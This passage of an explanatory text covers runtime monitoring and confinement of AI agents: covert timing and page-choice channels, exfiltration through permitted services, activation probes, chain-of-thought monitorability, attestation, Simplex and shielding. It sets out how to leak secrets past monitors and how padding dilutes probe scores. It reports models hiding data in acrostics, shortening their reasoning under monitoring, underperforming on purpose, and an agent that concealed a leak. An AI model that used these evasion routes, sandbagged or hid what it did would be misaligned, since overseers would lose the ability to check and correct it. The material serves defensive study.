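Even a perfectly isolated agent can leak a secret if it can influence anything that an outsider can observe. Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* considers a customer who wants to use somebody else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. The program could store the data in a file for the owner to collect, or hide it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, and the owner could read the data from the changing load. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because system load isn't intended to carry information.

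An agent behind a monitor could do something similar with the timing of its requests. Suppose it may fetch the weather forecast from one website, always with the same request. To leak a 256-bit secret key it has read, it waits one second before the next request to send a 0 and two seconds to send a 1. If half the bits are 1, sending the whole key takes 384 seconds. Anyone who can observe when the requests arrive can recover the key. The monitor checks every request and could block any of them, but none contains anything suspicious.

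The operator can close this channel by sending exactly one request every two seconds, including dummy requests when the agent has nothing to fetch. The gaps then carry no information, but the fixed schedule adds delays and useless traffic. The agent may also be able to leak information through its choice of pages. If it can pick any of 16 harmless web pages, each choice conveys four bits, and 64 requests are enough to leak the key. To close that channel, the proxy could fetch all 16 pages every time. This becomes impractical when the agent is supposed to search the web freely, since choosing what to read is part of its job. The monitor can't determine from a single run whether a choice carries a secret, which is the information flow problem again.

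Covert channels are much more dangerous for short secrets than for large amounts of data. At the speed of the weather example, a one-gigabyte file would take about 380 years to leak. Limiting how often an agent may send requests can therefore protect a large database fairly well, but a password or key needs stronger protection. The simplest protection is to keep the secret out of the environment, as Abdollahi and colleagues do with access keys.

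Their design also gives the agent fewer ways to signal to a hostile host, because files and network data no longer pass through the host. But the host still handles some operations that configure the agent's devices, and the agent could encode data in the values or timing of these operations. It could also signal by varying its use of hardware that both machines share. Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim to remove these channels.

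### Services beyond the boundary

Lampson also noted that any program the confined program calls must either be confined too or deserve the customer's trust, because otherwise it could pass the data on. For an agent, this second program is any outside service that the monitor lets it use.

The monitor checks every request an agent sends to an outside service, but not what the service does afterwards. Suppose the policy permits a translation service that accepts the address of a web page, fetches the page and returns it in English. An agent could put a secret into an address on an attacker's server and submit that address for translation. The monitor would record a request to a permitted service, and the service would send the secret to the attacker when it tried to fetch the page. A guarantee that secrets never reach unapproved servers therefore depends on the translation service, which makes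 the service part of the trusted computing base.

Permitting a service by name is especially weak when many customers share it. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, gives the example of GitHub, where companies store private code and anyone can publish text. An agent with access to GitHub's API could copy private code into a public snippet or put a secret key into a comment, and all of this traffic would go to the same permitted address. A monitor that reads the whole request can distinguish these operations, but only if its rules reflect what each one does. The path in the request can also mislead the monitor, because it may start with the company's own repository and then use `..` to lead somewhere else.

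Working agents need many services. The list of permitted domains in *Permission Denied*, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web, has 205 entries. To guarantee that no private code becomes public, somebody would have to establish that none of these services can publish or forward what the agent sends, or that the monitor blocks every request that would make them do so. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from their guarantees. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* records who is responsible for each assumption a proof depends on, such as a payment provider's promise to respect spending limits. The record identifies who is accountable if the promise is broken, but the proof can't ensure that the provider keeps it.

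The model provider usually receives more data than any other service, because every prompt goes to it. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but releases all of it unchecked. An operator who doesn't accept the provider seeing this data has to run the model on machines the operator controls, or on hardware that keeps the data secret from the provider.

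## Monitoring inside the server that runs the model

A model provider runs the inference server and can put hooks there, so it doesn't depend on a monitor at the customer's end. To generate a token, the server passes the text so far through the model's layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, a list of often several thousand numbers. From the last activation, the server calculates a score for each possible next token and samples one according to these scores. The provider's hooks can record every prompt, generated token and activation. They can also hold back an answer or a tool call until a monitor has checked it, unless the server has already streamed the tokens to the harness.

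A hook in the server therefore completely mediates the model's outputs, but not their effects. If the model requests the command `python fix.py`, the request passes through the server, and so does the script if the model wrote it. If the agent downloaded the script, the server may never receive its text. In both cases the script runs on another machine.

### Reading text and reading activations

A filter classifies prompts and answers as acceptable or not, often with a second language model. A reasoning monitor also reads the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. A probe classifies the model's activations without needing any of this text.

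Monitors that read text are expensive. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, according to a rule of thumb in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the price of monitoring one agent run, which in simplified form is

cost = κ_in · R + κ_out · N · W.

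Here R is the number of tokens the monitor reads, W is the number it writes in its verdicts, N is the number of verdicts it averages for each score, and the two κ are the prices per token. R depends heavily on how often the monitor rereads earlier text. In a run of 100 messages of 500 tokens each, a monitor that judges every message separately reads 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole run after each new message reads about 2.5 million, but it can connect a harmless-looking request at the start with another at the end.

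Probes are much cheaper because the server has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest kind, the linear probe. Let x₁ to xₙ be the activations of a prompt's n tokens at one layer, each a list of d numbers. The probe has a list w of d weights, which engineers fit to labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by the weights, adds up the products and averages the results over all tokens:

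f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n.

The server raises an alarm if σ(f + b) > τ, where b is a fitted constant, τ is the threshold and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In a toy model with d = 2, w = (2, −1), b = −3 and τ = 0.5, a prompt with the activations (1, 0) and (3, 1) gets token scores of 2 and 5. Their mean is f = 3.5, and σ(3.5 − 3) is about 0.62, which is above τ, so the alarm goes off. If the same two activations appear among 98 others that score 0, f falls to 0.07 and σ(−2.93) is about 0.05, so the alarm stays off. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful request in a long document. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes generalised poorly from short prompts to long ones, and designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

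A linear probe needs about 2d operations per token, where d is the number of values in each activation it reads. For a model with 70 billion parameters and d = 8,192, that is about 16,000 operations, while a monitor as large as the model would need 140 billion. Reading out the activations adds little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured no detectable delay on a model with 7 billion parameters when the server handled one sequence at a time, and a delay of 0.067% when it handled eight at once.

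Storing all the activations would take a lot of space, about 1.3 megabytes per token if that 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and uses two bytes per number. Running the probe immediately and discarding the activations is more practical. An operator who later wants to apply a new probe to old conversations can run the text through the model again, if the text still exists.

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the 8% in between did better still, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. However, these methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

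Even the rate of false alarms is hard to set in advance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used 100 harmless AgentDojo cases to choose a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the rate on the test data was 18.67%. A threshold meant to keep the rate below 5% produced no false alarms.

### What the record means

A hook in an operating system receives an operation such as "write to this file", and the system's own code defines what that operation does, but nothing comparable defines what an activation means. The record contains the whole computation, but a probe's score only shows that the activations resemble those from examples that people labelled as harmful. If the model does something harmful and its activations resemble none of those examples, the server will record it without raising an alarm.

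A model's chain of thought need not describe the computation that led to its answer, even though it is in words and so seems easier to interpret. The model generates those words as it generates any other text. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, therefore study monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from a record such as its chain of thought. The prediction can fail because the record lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. The record doesn't have to include every step. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 because the monitor can work that out itself.

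One way to measure monitorability is to change the task, such as by adding a hint, and compare the model's answers with and without the change. If the hint changes the answers, the monitor should be able to detect the hint's influence in the reasoning. The score depends on how many real cases the monitor detects and how often it correctly reports that there is nothing to detect.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the monitorability of its new model GPT-6 Astra had fallen relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for three monitors, all of which also received the task itself:

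| Monitor | What it reads | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | the chain of thought | lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions only | tool calls, their results and final answers | higher |
| Full context | the reasoning and the actions | lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, was more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When the reasoning was longer, much of the gap closed, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning justified them on seemingly independent grounds.

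The improvement in the second row is less reassuring than it looks. In one test, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less well. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when it was not allowed to reason in writing. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. For such tasks, a monitor that reads text can check only the model's actions. This is often enough to detect a destructive action, but not deliberately poor work, which looks much like an honest failure.

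In one evaluation, Astra made its reasoning disproportionately short when told that a monitor was reading it, and sometimes escaped detection as a result. Astra could also underperform without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, but not how often it evades monitors on its own. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI is now investigating monitors based on activations as an alternative.

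Future model architectures may further reduce the written record. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning becomes completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly sure the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. An inference server would still compute every activation in the extra passes, so a provider could record all of the reasoning even if none of it were in words.

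### How an outsider can check that a monitor ran

The provider knows which hooks its server contains, but a customer normally has to trust what the provider says about them. A trusted execution environment can give the customer evidence. It is an area of a computer in which the hardware protects a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. The evidence is called attestation, and the hardware signs it to show which software is running in that area.

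Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to prove that an agent's answer passed through a particular safety check, which they call a guardrail. The developer keeps the agent secret but publishes the guardrail. The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer puts the guardrail into a public program f, which handles all the agent's inputs and outputs.
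2. The protected environment loads f and records a measurement m. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.
3. The developer loads the secret agent into the running program.
4. A user sends a request x. The program runs the agent under the guardrail, obtains the response r and computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r).
5. The platform signs a document containing m and d with a key that the developer can't access.
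6. The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the published code, and compares d with the hash of the request and response.

The value m would not match if the developer had removed the guardrail, and d would not match if the developer had changed the answer afterwards. Jin and colleagues simulated both kinds of tampering and altered the signed document, and the check detected every attempt. Running the agent in the protected environment made responses 25 to 38% slower, and each signature added a tenth of a second. The computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

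In this experiment, the model and the content filter ran on outside services, so the signature covered the program that called them but not the servers that ran them. Newer hardware can extend this coverage to the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a chain of attestation that covers the processor and the graphics chips that run the model. Prompts, activations and weights stay protected in memory and on the connections between the chips, and the graphics chip releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

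Signatures can also connect a monitor's verdict to a particular output. Otherwise a provider could attach a favourable verdict on one output to a different one. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), one signature covers the model, its instructions, its inputs and its output. A second covers the verdict, the monitor that produced it and the first signature. *Attestable Audits* (2025) similarly connects an output to the model that produced it and to that model's score on an earlier safety test.

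All this is useful only if the outsider knows which software a measurement corresponds to. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's private inference service because outsiders can't inspect its closed code, which makes its assurances hard to verify. The paper also describes Anthropic's white paper on the subject as only a high-level overview.

### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that a certain program ran on genuine hardware, but not that the program works well. The content filter that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. A malicious developer can also study a published guardrail until they find a way to get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

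The program must also be impossible to bypass from inside. The measurement in step 2 doesn't cover the secret agent loaded in step 3. If that agent can run arbitrary commands in the protected environment, it may be able to avoid the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only prompts in step 3, not executable code.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a protected environment does not by itself restrict what a program sends over the network or writes to disk. The paper's system, CORDE, records the exact contents, recipient and stated reason before any user data leaves the environment. In a demonstration, a web page tricked an agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent then gave the user the café opening hours they had asked for and didn't mention the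 leak. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find the secret in the log afterwards.

A dishonest provider could keep two such logs and show the user the one without the leak, even if both log services run the correct software and pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own cryptographic key. Before sending any data, the user checks which key the inference server is tied to, and later accepts only records signed with that key. Recording disclosures this way added 0.44% to an agent's task time.

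A provider could do the same with the model by running one copy on an attested server with a monitor and another elsewhere without one. A hospital that rejects unsigned answers can still be sure that the agreed program handled its own requests. A regulator who wants to know that nobody uses the model without a monitor learns much less, because signatures from one server provide no information about the others. The regulator would need to account for every copy of the weights and every machine that could run them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing models in use and rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

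Customers may also object to the monitor keeping information between requests. It has to do so because some harmful plans become visible only over several requests, but many companies require that the provider keep none of their data. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system in which automated software reviews related requests together. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer controls the stored text or the keys to it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, describes combining safety checks with attestation as an open area of exploration.

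### A monitor that removes forbidden tokens

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes enforcing the policy each time the model generates a token. The policy is written as a finite automaton, much like Schneider's security automaton with tokens as its steps. Before the server samples a token, it looks up which tokens the automaton permits next and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. This makes their probability exactly zero, so the model can't generate them, regardless of its training. In Sharma's example, a regulator halves the maximum dose of a cancer drug to 0.75 mg/m², and the server prevents the model from writing a higher number in a dosage order.

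Sharma checked the design with a model checker, a program that goes through every state a simplified description of a system can reach. It found 324 distinct states and no path by which an invalid action received permission. The description contained one agent, at most five versions of the policy and three possible actions (`safe_dosage`, `unsafe_dosage` and `escalate_case`).

The check is exhaustive within those limits, and checks of this kind are good at finding mistakes in how updates and network failures interact. But it shows only that the system refuses actions already labelled unsafe. The hard part is writing an automaton that excludes every unsafe dose, which Sharma lists as an assumption. A permitted dose can still harm a patient who takes another drug. Unlike the seL4 proof, the check covers a description of the software rather than the code. It also leaves out cases where several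 agents act at once.

The surrounding design also has gaps. A new policy can take up to 59 seconds to take effect, and Sharma calculates that the agents in the example could take about 8,194 actions under the old policy in that time. Nobody has measured whether the design meets its target delay of less than a millisecond. Sharma also cites StackWarp, an attack that breaks the protection of some AMD processors on which the design could run.

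The paper is inconsistent about where the masking happens. Its architecture diagram shows an untrusted graphics chip sending the scores to a protected processor, which masks them. A later passage places the masking on the graphics chip. If that chip is untrusted, whoever controls it could skip the mask. Even if the protected processor does the masking, they could sample tokens directly from the unmasked scores. Sharma partly addresses this by tying the credentials for actions to the protected environment, so that a tool can reject a request generated outside it.

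### Why released weights end the guarantee

Every guarantee in the server depends on the model running only there. If the weights are published or stolen, anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can load them into their own server and leave out the filter, the probe and the mask. Attestation can't prevent this, because someone who wants an unmonitored model has no reason to ask for a signature.

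The new operator can also change the model. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) removes safeguards built into the model. Controls outside the model can survive if the operator must use a platform that enforces them. Ansari bases the ratings on commercial providers and treats models run on people's own machines as a limit on the ratings' scope.

A developer could instead distribute encrypted weights and give the key only to servers that prove they run the monitor. *Attestable Audits* sends encrypted models to a protected environment, and CORDE releases the keys to stored conversations only to a server with the right measurement. The same method could let a developer run a model in other companies' data centres without giving up the hooks. However, a model restricted to approved servers would no longer be open, and the guarantee would end once somebody extracted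 an unencrypted copy.

Open weights help operators who want a monitor. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can attach any probe it likes, while a customer of a hosted model usually can't access the activations. People who deal with an open-weight agent run by someone else have to rely on their own controls. A bank, for example, can refuse a transfer that lacks a valid credential, whichever server generated the request.

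## When sensitive actions can be listed and when they cannot

Someone has to decide which operations the monitor should stop at each hook. For some learned systems, engineers can list them all. Most of these systems control machines. They choose from a short list of commands, and sensors can detect failures such as an overflowing tank. A monitor can then guarantee safety even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

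### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s and Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It gives one machine two controllers. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller performs worse, but engineers have shown that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the actuator, the part that moves the machine. The advanced controller has no other connection to the actuator, so the decision module mediates every command it sends. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional form, in which engineers certify only the decision module and the baseline controller.

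The decision module forwards a command from the advanced controller only if the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the module checks every tenth of a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks, so the module has to start braking once the wall is less than 42 metres away. A module that waited until the wall was 10 metres away would correctly detect the danger, but too late for any command to prevent the crash.

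Schneider's monitor only has to halt its target, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so Simplex needs a safe replacement for the command it rejects. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The decision module can also return control to the advanced controller once the machine is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

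The guarantee holds only if the decision module and the baseline controller run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system fault could crash either of them, so the operating system is part of the trusted computing base. The baseline controller doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that runtime checks can replace this verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

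Aviation has a standard for such designs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is mainly for drones and applies to any function without conventional certification, including machine learning. Designers set bounds on the aircraft's behaviour in advance. When the aircraft crosses a threshold derived from these bounds, a safety monitor triggers a switch that passes control to a recovery function. Any violation of the bounds counts as a failure of the safety system, whatever the uncertified function did. Designers must also determine the conditions under which both the monitor and a recovery function work, because the aircraft is protected only under those conditions.

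The standard is still active, and ASTM lists a machine-learning autopilot among its worked examples. ASTM says engineers can later upgrade the uncertified function with few changes to the aircraft's approval. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also bases its runtime protection on Simplex, with the aim of limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller.

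### A safe set on a grid

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, so the system may try harmful actions unless something prevents them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes placing a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield either offers the learner only safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses. Replacing actions also works with a system that is already trained, without changing it.

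Suppose a robot moves around a warehouse with twelve floor cells. It can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Cell D2 is an open stairwell. Oil covers B2 and C2, where the robot may slide one cell east regardless of its command.

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (north) | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | oil, unsafe | oil, unsafe | stairwell |
| 1 (south) | safe | safe | safe | safe |

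Engineers compute the safe set once, before the robot starts:

1. They begin with every cell except the stairwell, which gives a set W₀ of eleven cells.
2. They remove each cell on which no command is certain to keep the robot inside the set. On C2 the robot may slide into the stairwell whatever it does, so W₁ has ten cells.
3. They repeat this with the smaller set. On B2 the robot may slide onto C2, which is no longer in the set, so W₂ has nine cells.
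4. Another round removes nothing, because the robot can safely stay on any of the remaining cells.

The safe set is therefore W = {A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, A3, B3, C3, D3}. In general,

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some command a has all its possible outcomes from s in Wₖ}.

With finitely many states, the set eventually stops shrinking. A switch in front of the motors then lets a command through only if all its possible outcomes lie in W. Suppose the robot starts on A2 and should drive to D3:

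| Robot's cell | Command from the controller | Where it leads | Command the switch sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | east | B2, outside W | stay |
| A2 | north | A3 | north |
| A3 | east | B3 | east |
| B3 | east | C3 | east |
| C3 | south | C2, outside W | stay |
| C3 | east | D3 | east |

A monitor whose only rule was "never enter D2" would have let the robot drive onto B2. If the robot had then slid to C2, no command would have been certain to prevent the fall. The shield avoids this situation with any controller, even one that picks commands at random or has been sabotaged.

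Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and its inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. An open valve can add 2 litres per second while nothing flows out. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because the water could rise by 6 litres before the valve may close again.

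They also prove that the shield restricts the learner no more than necessary, forbidding an action only if the environment, as the engineers described it, could then cause a violation. If the description is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if oil spreads to A2, the shield still treats A2 as safe, but the robot could slide from there to B2.

A shield that refuses every risk may leave the learner with very few options. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe shields that permit small risks. They define the risk of action a in state s as

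risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and m(s′) is the probability of a later accident if the safest possible actions follow. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

Suppose the robot slides with probability 0.1 on each oily cell. On C2, even the safest commands, north and south, leave a 0.1 probability of falling, so m(C2) = 0.1. A fall from B2 requires two slides in a row, so m(B2) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Driving east from A2 therefore has a risk of 0.01. A shield with δ = 0.05 permits it, and one with δ = 0.001 does not. δ limits the risk of each decision, not the total risk over time. If the robot crosses B2 a hundred times, the probability of at least one fall is about 63%.

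In Pranger and Könighofer's tests on similar grids with lava and slippery tiles, shielded learners had few accidents. An unshielded learner kept having them even after it learned to do the task reasonably well. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. Engineers must also supply a model of the environment, and the current tool represents every state individually, so it works only for small state spaces.

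### What a general-purpose model lacks

The robot had five commands with known outcomes, an accident that engineers could define as a single cell, and a safe command on every dry cell. An agent with a shell and an internet connection has a safe command in many situations because it can usually stop, though stopping halfway through changing a database can be unsafe. The larger difficulty is that nobody can define all the accidents or predict the outcome of every command.

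Suppose an administrator asks an agent to give a new colleague access to a server. The agent adds the colleague's key to the file that lists who may log in. If a malicious web page had tricked the agent into adding a stranger's key, the agent would have written a line in the same format to the same file. The two writes differ only in who owns the key and whether the administrator wanted that person to have access, and the write itself contains neither fact.

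The file is obviously important, so engineers can list it as a sensitive object and have the monitor check every write to it. But the list doesn't specify which writes to refuse. In an operating system, an administrator specifies this by setting permissions.

Harm can also lie in a sequence of steps that are harmless individually. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a policy as a function of the whole path:

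π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A identifies the agent, P is the path it has taken so far, s* is the step it proposes next, and Σ is a record that all agents in the organisation share. The result is the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. An ordinary list of permissions is a special case that uses only A and the type of s*, and returns 0 or 1. It can forbid an agent to send email, but it can't allow email until the agent has read confidential data and forbid it afterwards.

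The shared record matters when several agents work together. In one of the paper's examples, a financial institution has an advisory agent and a trading agent, and an information barrier is supposed to separate their data. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so a monitor can detect the breach only if it has information about both.

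A monitor can enforce the example policies of Kaptein and colleagues because, like Schneider's rule "no Send after FileRead", they require it to remember only a few facts, such as the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read. But somebody has to specify the harmful sequences in advance, such as reading a database and then emailing an outsider. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not choose their actions to get around the monitor, an assumption they call fragile. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, whose product serves as the example implementation.

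A model can cause harm without using a tool, for example by telling a patient to take the wrong dose or persuading somebody of a falsehood. In both cases, the harness performs the same operation, returning text to the user. A hook can intercept every answer, but nobody can list the harmful ones. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and moving one decimal point can make a safe answer dangerous. The harm happens later, when the reader acts on the text in a place where there is no hook.

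### What the theorems about filters rule out

If nobody can list the harmful actions and texts, a monitor has to recognise them by what they do or mean. Several theorems limit how well any monitor can do this.

The oldest comes from the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The argument also works for effects such as deleting a database. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever delete the customer database. Take any program p that only performs calculations, and write a program q that runs p and then deletes the database. Program q deletes the database exactly if p finishes. The checker's answer about q would reveal whether p ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm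 can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is right about every program. It allows a checker that rejects any program it can't analyse, though such a checker will also reject some harmless ones. The verifier in software fault isolation works this way, rejecting code that lacks the required checks. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle check any program correctly, but it could take far too long.

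The theorem matters less for the many actions that a monitor can block as the agent attempts them. A monitor on the database can let a script run and block any deletion it attempts, so it doesn't have to predict whether the script will delete anything. Prediction becomes necessary if the effect happens where the monitor can't block it, for instance when a user runs the model's code on another machine.

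Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this reasoning to semantic filters, the language-model filters that judge text by its meaning. Language models can write programs and follow instructions that work like programs, so a perfect semantic filter would have to solve problems that no algorithm can solve. They also argued that judging each answer correctly would not be enough because, as with other harmful sequences, several permissible answers can together amount to forbidden information.

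The undecidability argument doesn't apply to a filter that compares each answer with a fixed list of approved texts. A bank, for example, could check every output of an assistant that chooses from 200 approved answers, although such an assistant would no longer be general-purpose. The argument also doesn't determine how often a filter fails in practice. A filter could still be right about 99.9% of the texts it actually receives.

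Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof concerns filters with much less computing time than the model, and it relies on cryptographic assumptions about how long certain problems take to solve. They also prove a related result for output filters in a particular setting. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot ensure its safety without access to its internals.

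These results show that a small filter that uses little computing power cannot guarantee the behaviour of some much more capable models. They don't show that filters fail on most prompts people write. Monitors that use as much computing power as the model or read its activations might still work, but the results don't establish that they do. A rule that limits refunds to 200 euros is unaffected, because the monitor can enforce it without interpreting the prompt.

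### A second model as judge

The usual remedy is to let a second language model decide the cases that no fixed rule covers, as Kairos and AgentBouncer do. Even if the agent cannot bypass the hook, such a monitor is only as reliable as the second model's decisions.

A model-based judge does not meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Engineers can analyse the warehouse switch completely because it only checks whether a cell is in W. A language model typically has billions of weights, and there is no precise definition of "harmful" to verify them against. Testing can only estimate the model's error rate on cases like those tested.

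Using a model-based judge puts a learned component inside the trusted computing base, which Simplex avoids. Mehmood and colleagues could use an unverified baseline controller because a separate check tested its commands. The judge has no comparable check, because a simple program that could recognise its wrong verdicts would make the judge unnecessary.

The judge also reads material that the agent has collected, and an attacker may have written some of it. The attacker might therefore influence a verdict even if the judge's software is tamper-proof.

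Kaptein and colleagues also object to using a judge as a policy, because they require a policy to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise the monitor might permit an action on one run and refuse it on the next, and an auditor could not reproduce the decision from the log. They treat a call to a judge as another step in the agent's path. An operator could make a judge model's verdicts repeatable by removing the randomness from how it generates text. That would help the auditor, but the judge would also repeat its mistakes.

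The consequences of a wrong verdict depend on what the judge can decide. In Kairos, the judge can't overturn a fixed rule, so the fixed rules hold even if every verdict is wrong. Refusing everything the rules leave open would remove the need for a judge but would make the agent much less useful.

### Calculating the risk of a wrong verdict

Judges and other tools make mistakes, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate how likely these mistakes are to cause a violation. Engineers first test each tool on cases with known answers. They then use the number of tests and failures to calculate an upper limit on the tool's true failure rate at a chosen confidence level. If a tool makes no mistakes in 100 tests, the limit at 95% confidence is still about 3%.

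The monitor then follows these probabilities through the agent's run. In the paper's example, an agent removes sensitive data from `a.txt`, combines the result with `b.txt`, and sends the combined file to an outside company. A classifier gives `a.txt` a 90% probability of being sensitive and `b.txt` a 20% probability. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

To find the highest possible risk, the monitor makes no assumption about how these events are related. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen is at most the smaller of p and q. The probability that at least one happens is at most p + q, or 1 if the sum is larger. Many other methods assume the events are independent, which gives probabilities of pq and p + q − pq.

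| File | When it is sensitive | Highest possible risk | Risk if the events are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| redacted copy of `a.txt` | `a.txt` was sensitive and the redaction failed | 10% | 9% |
| combined file | the redacted copy or `b.txt` is sensitive | 30% | 27.2% |

If the company blocks every transfer with a risk of 30% or more, the monitor blocks this one, while a monitor that assumes independence lets it through. The two risk estimates can differ much more when the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If the runs were independent, both would fail in only 1% of cases. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the real figure could be 10%.

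Keeping the probabilities also avoids errors from rounding each judgement to yes or no. In another example, an agent tries to send an outside service material based on two messages. A classifier puts the probability that each message contains protected information at 45% and 25%, respectively. A monitor that ignores everything below 50% would treat both messages as harmless, even though the probability that at least one contains protected information could be as high as 70%.

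The same issue affects how Kaptein and colleagues combine policies. They calculate the probability of at least one violation as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is correct only if the violations are independent. With twenty policies that each return 5%, the formula gives 64%. The true probability could be anywhere from 5%, if all the policies react to the same event, to 100%, if no two violations can happen together. They also acknowledge that the scores in their example implementation are severity ratings not yet calibrated as probabilities.

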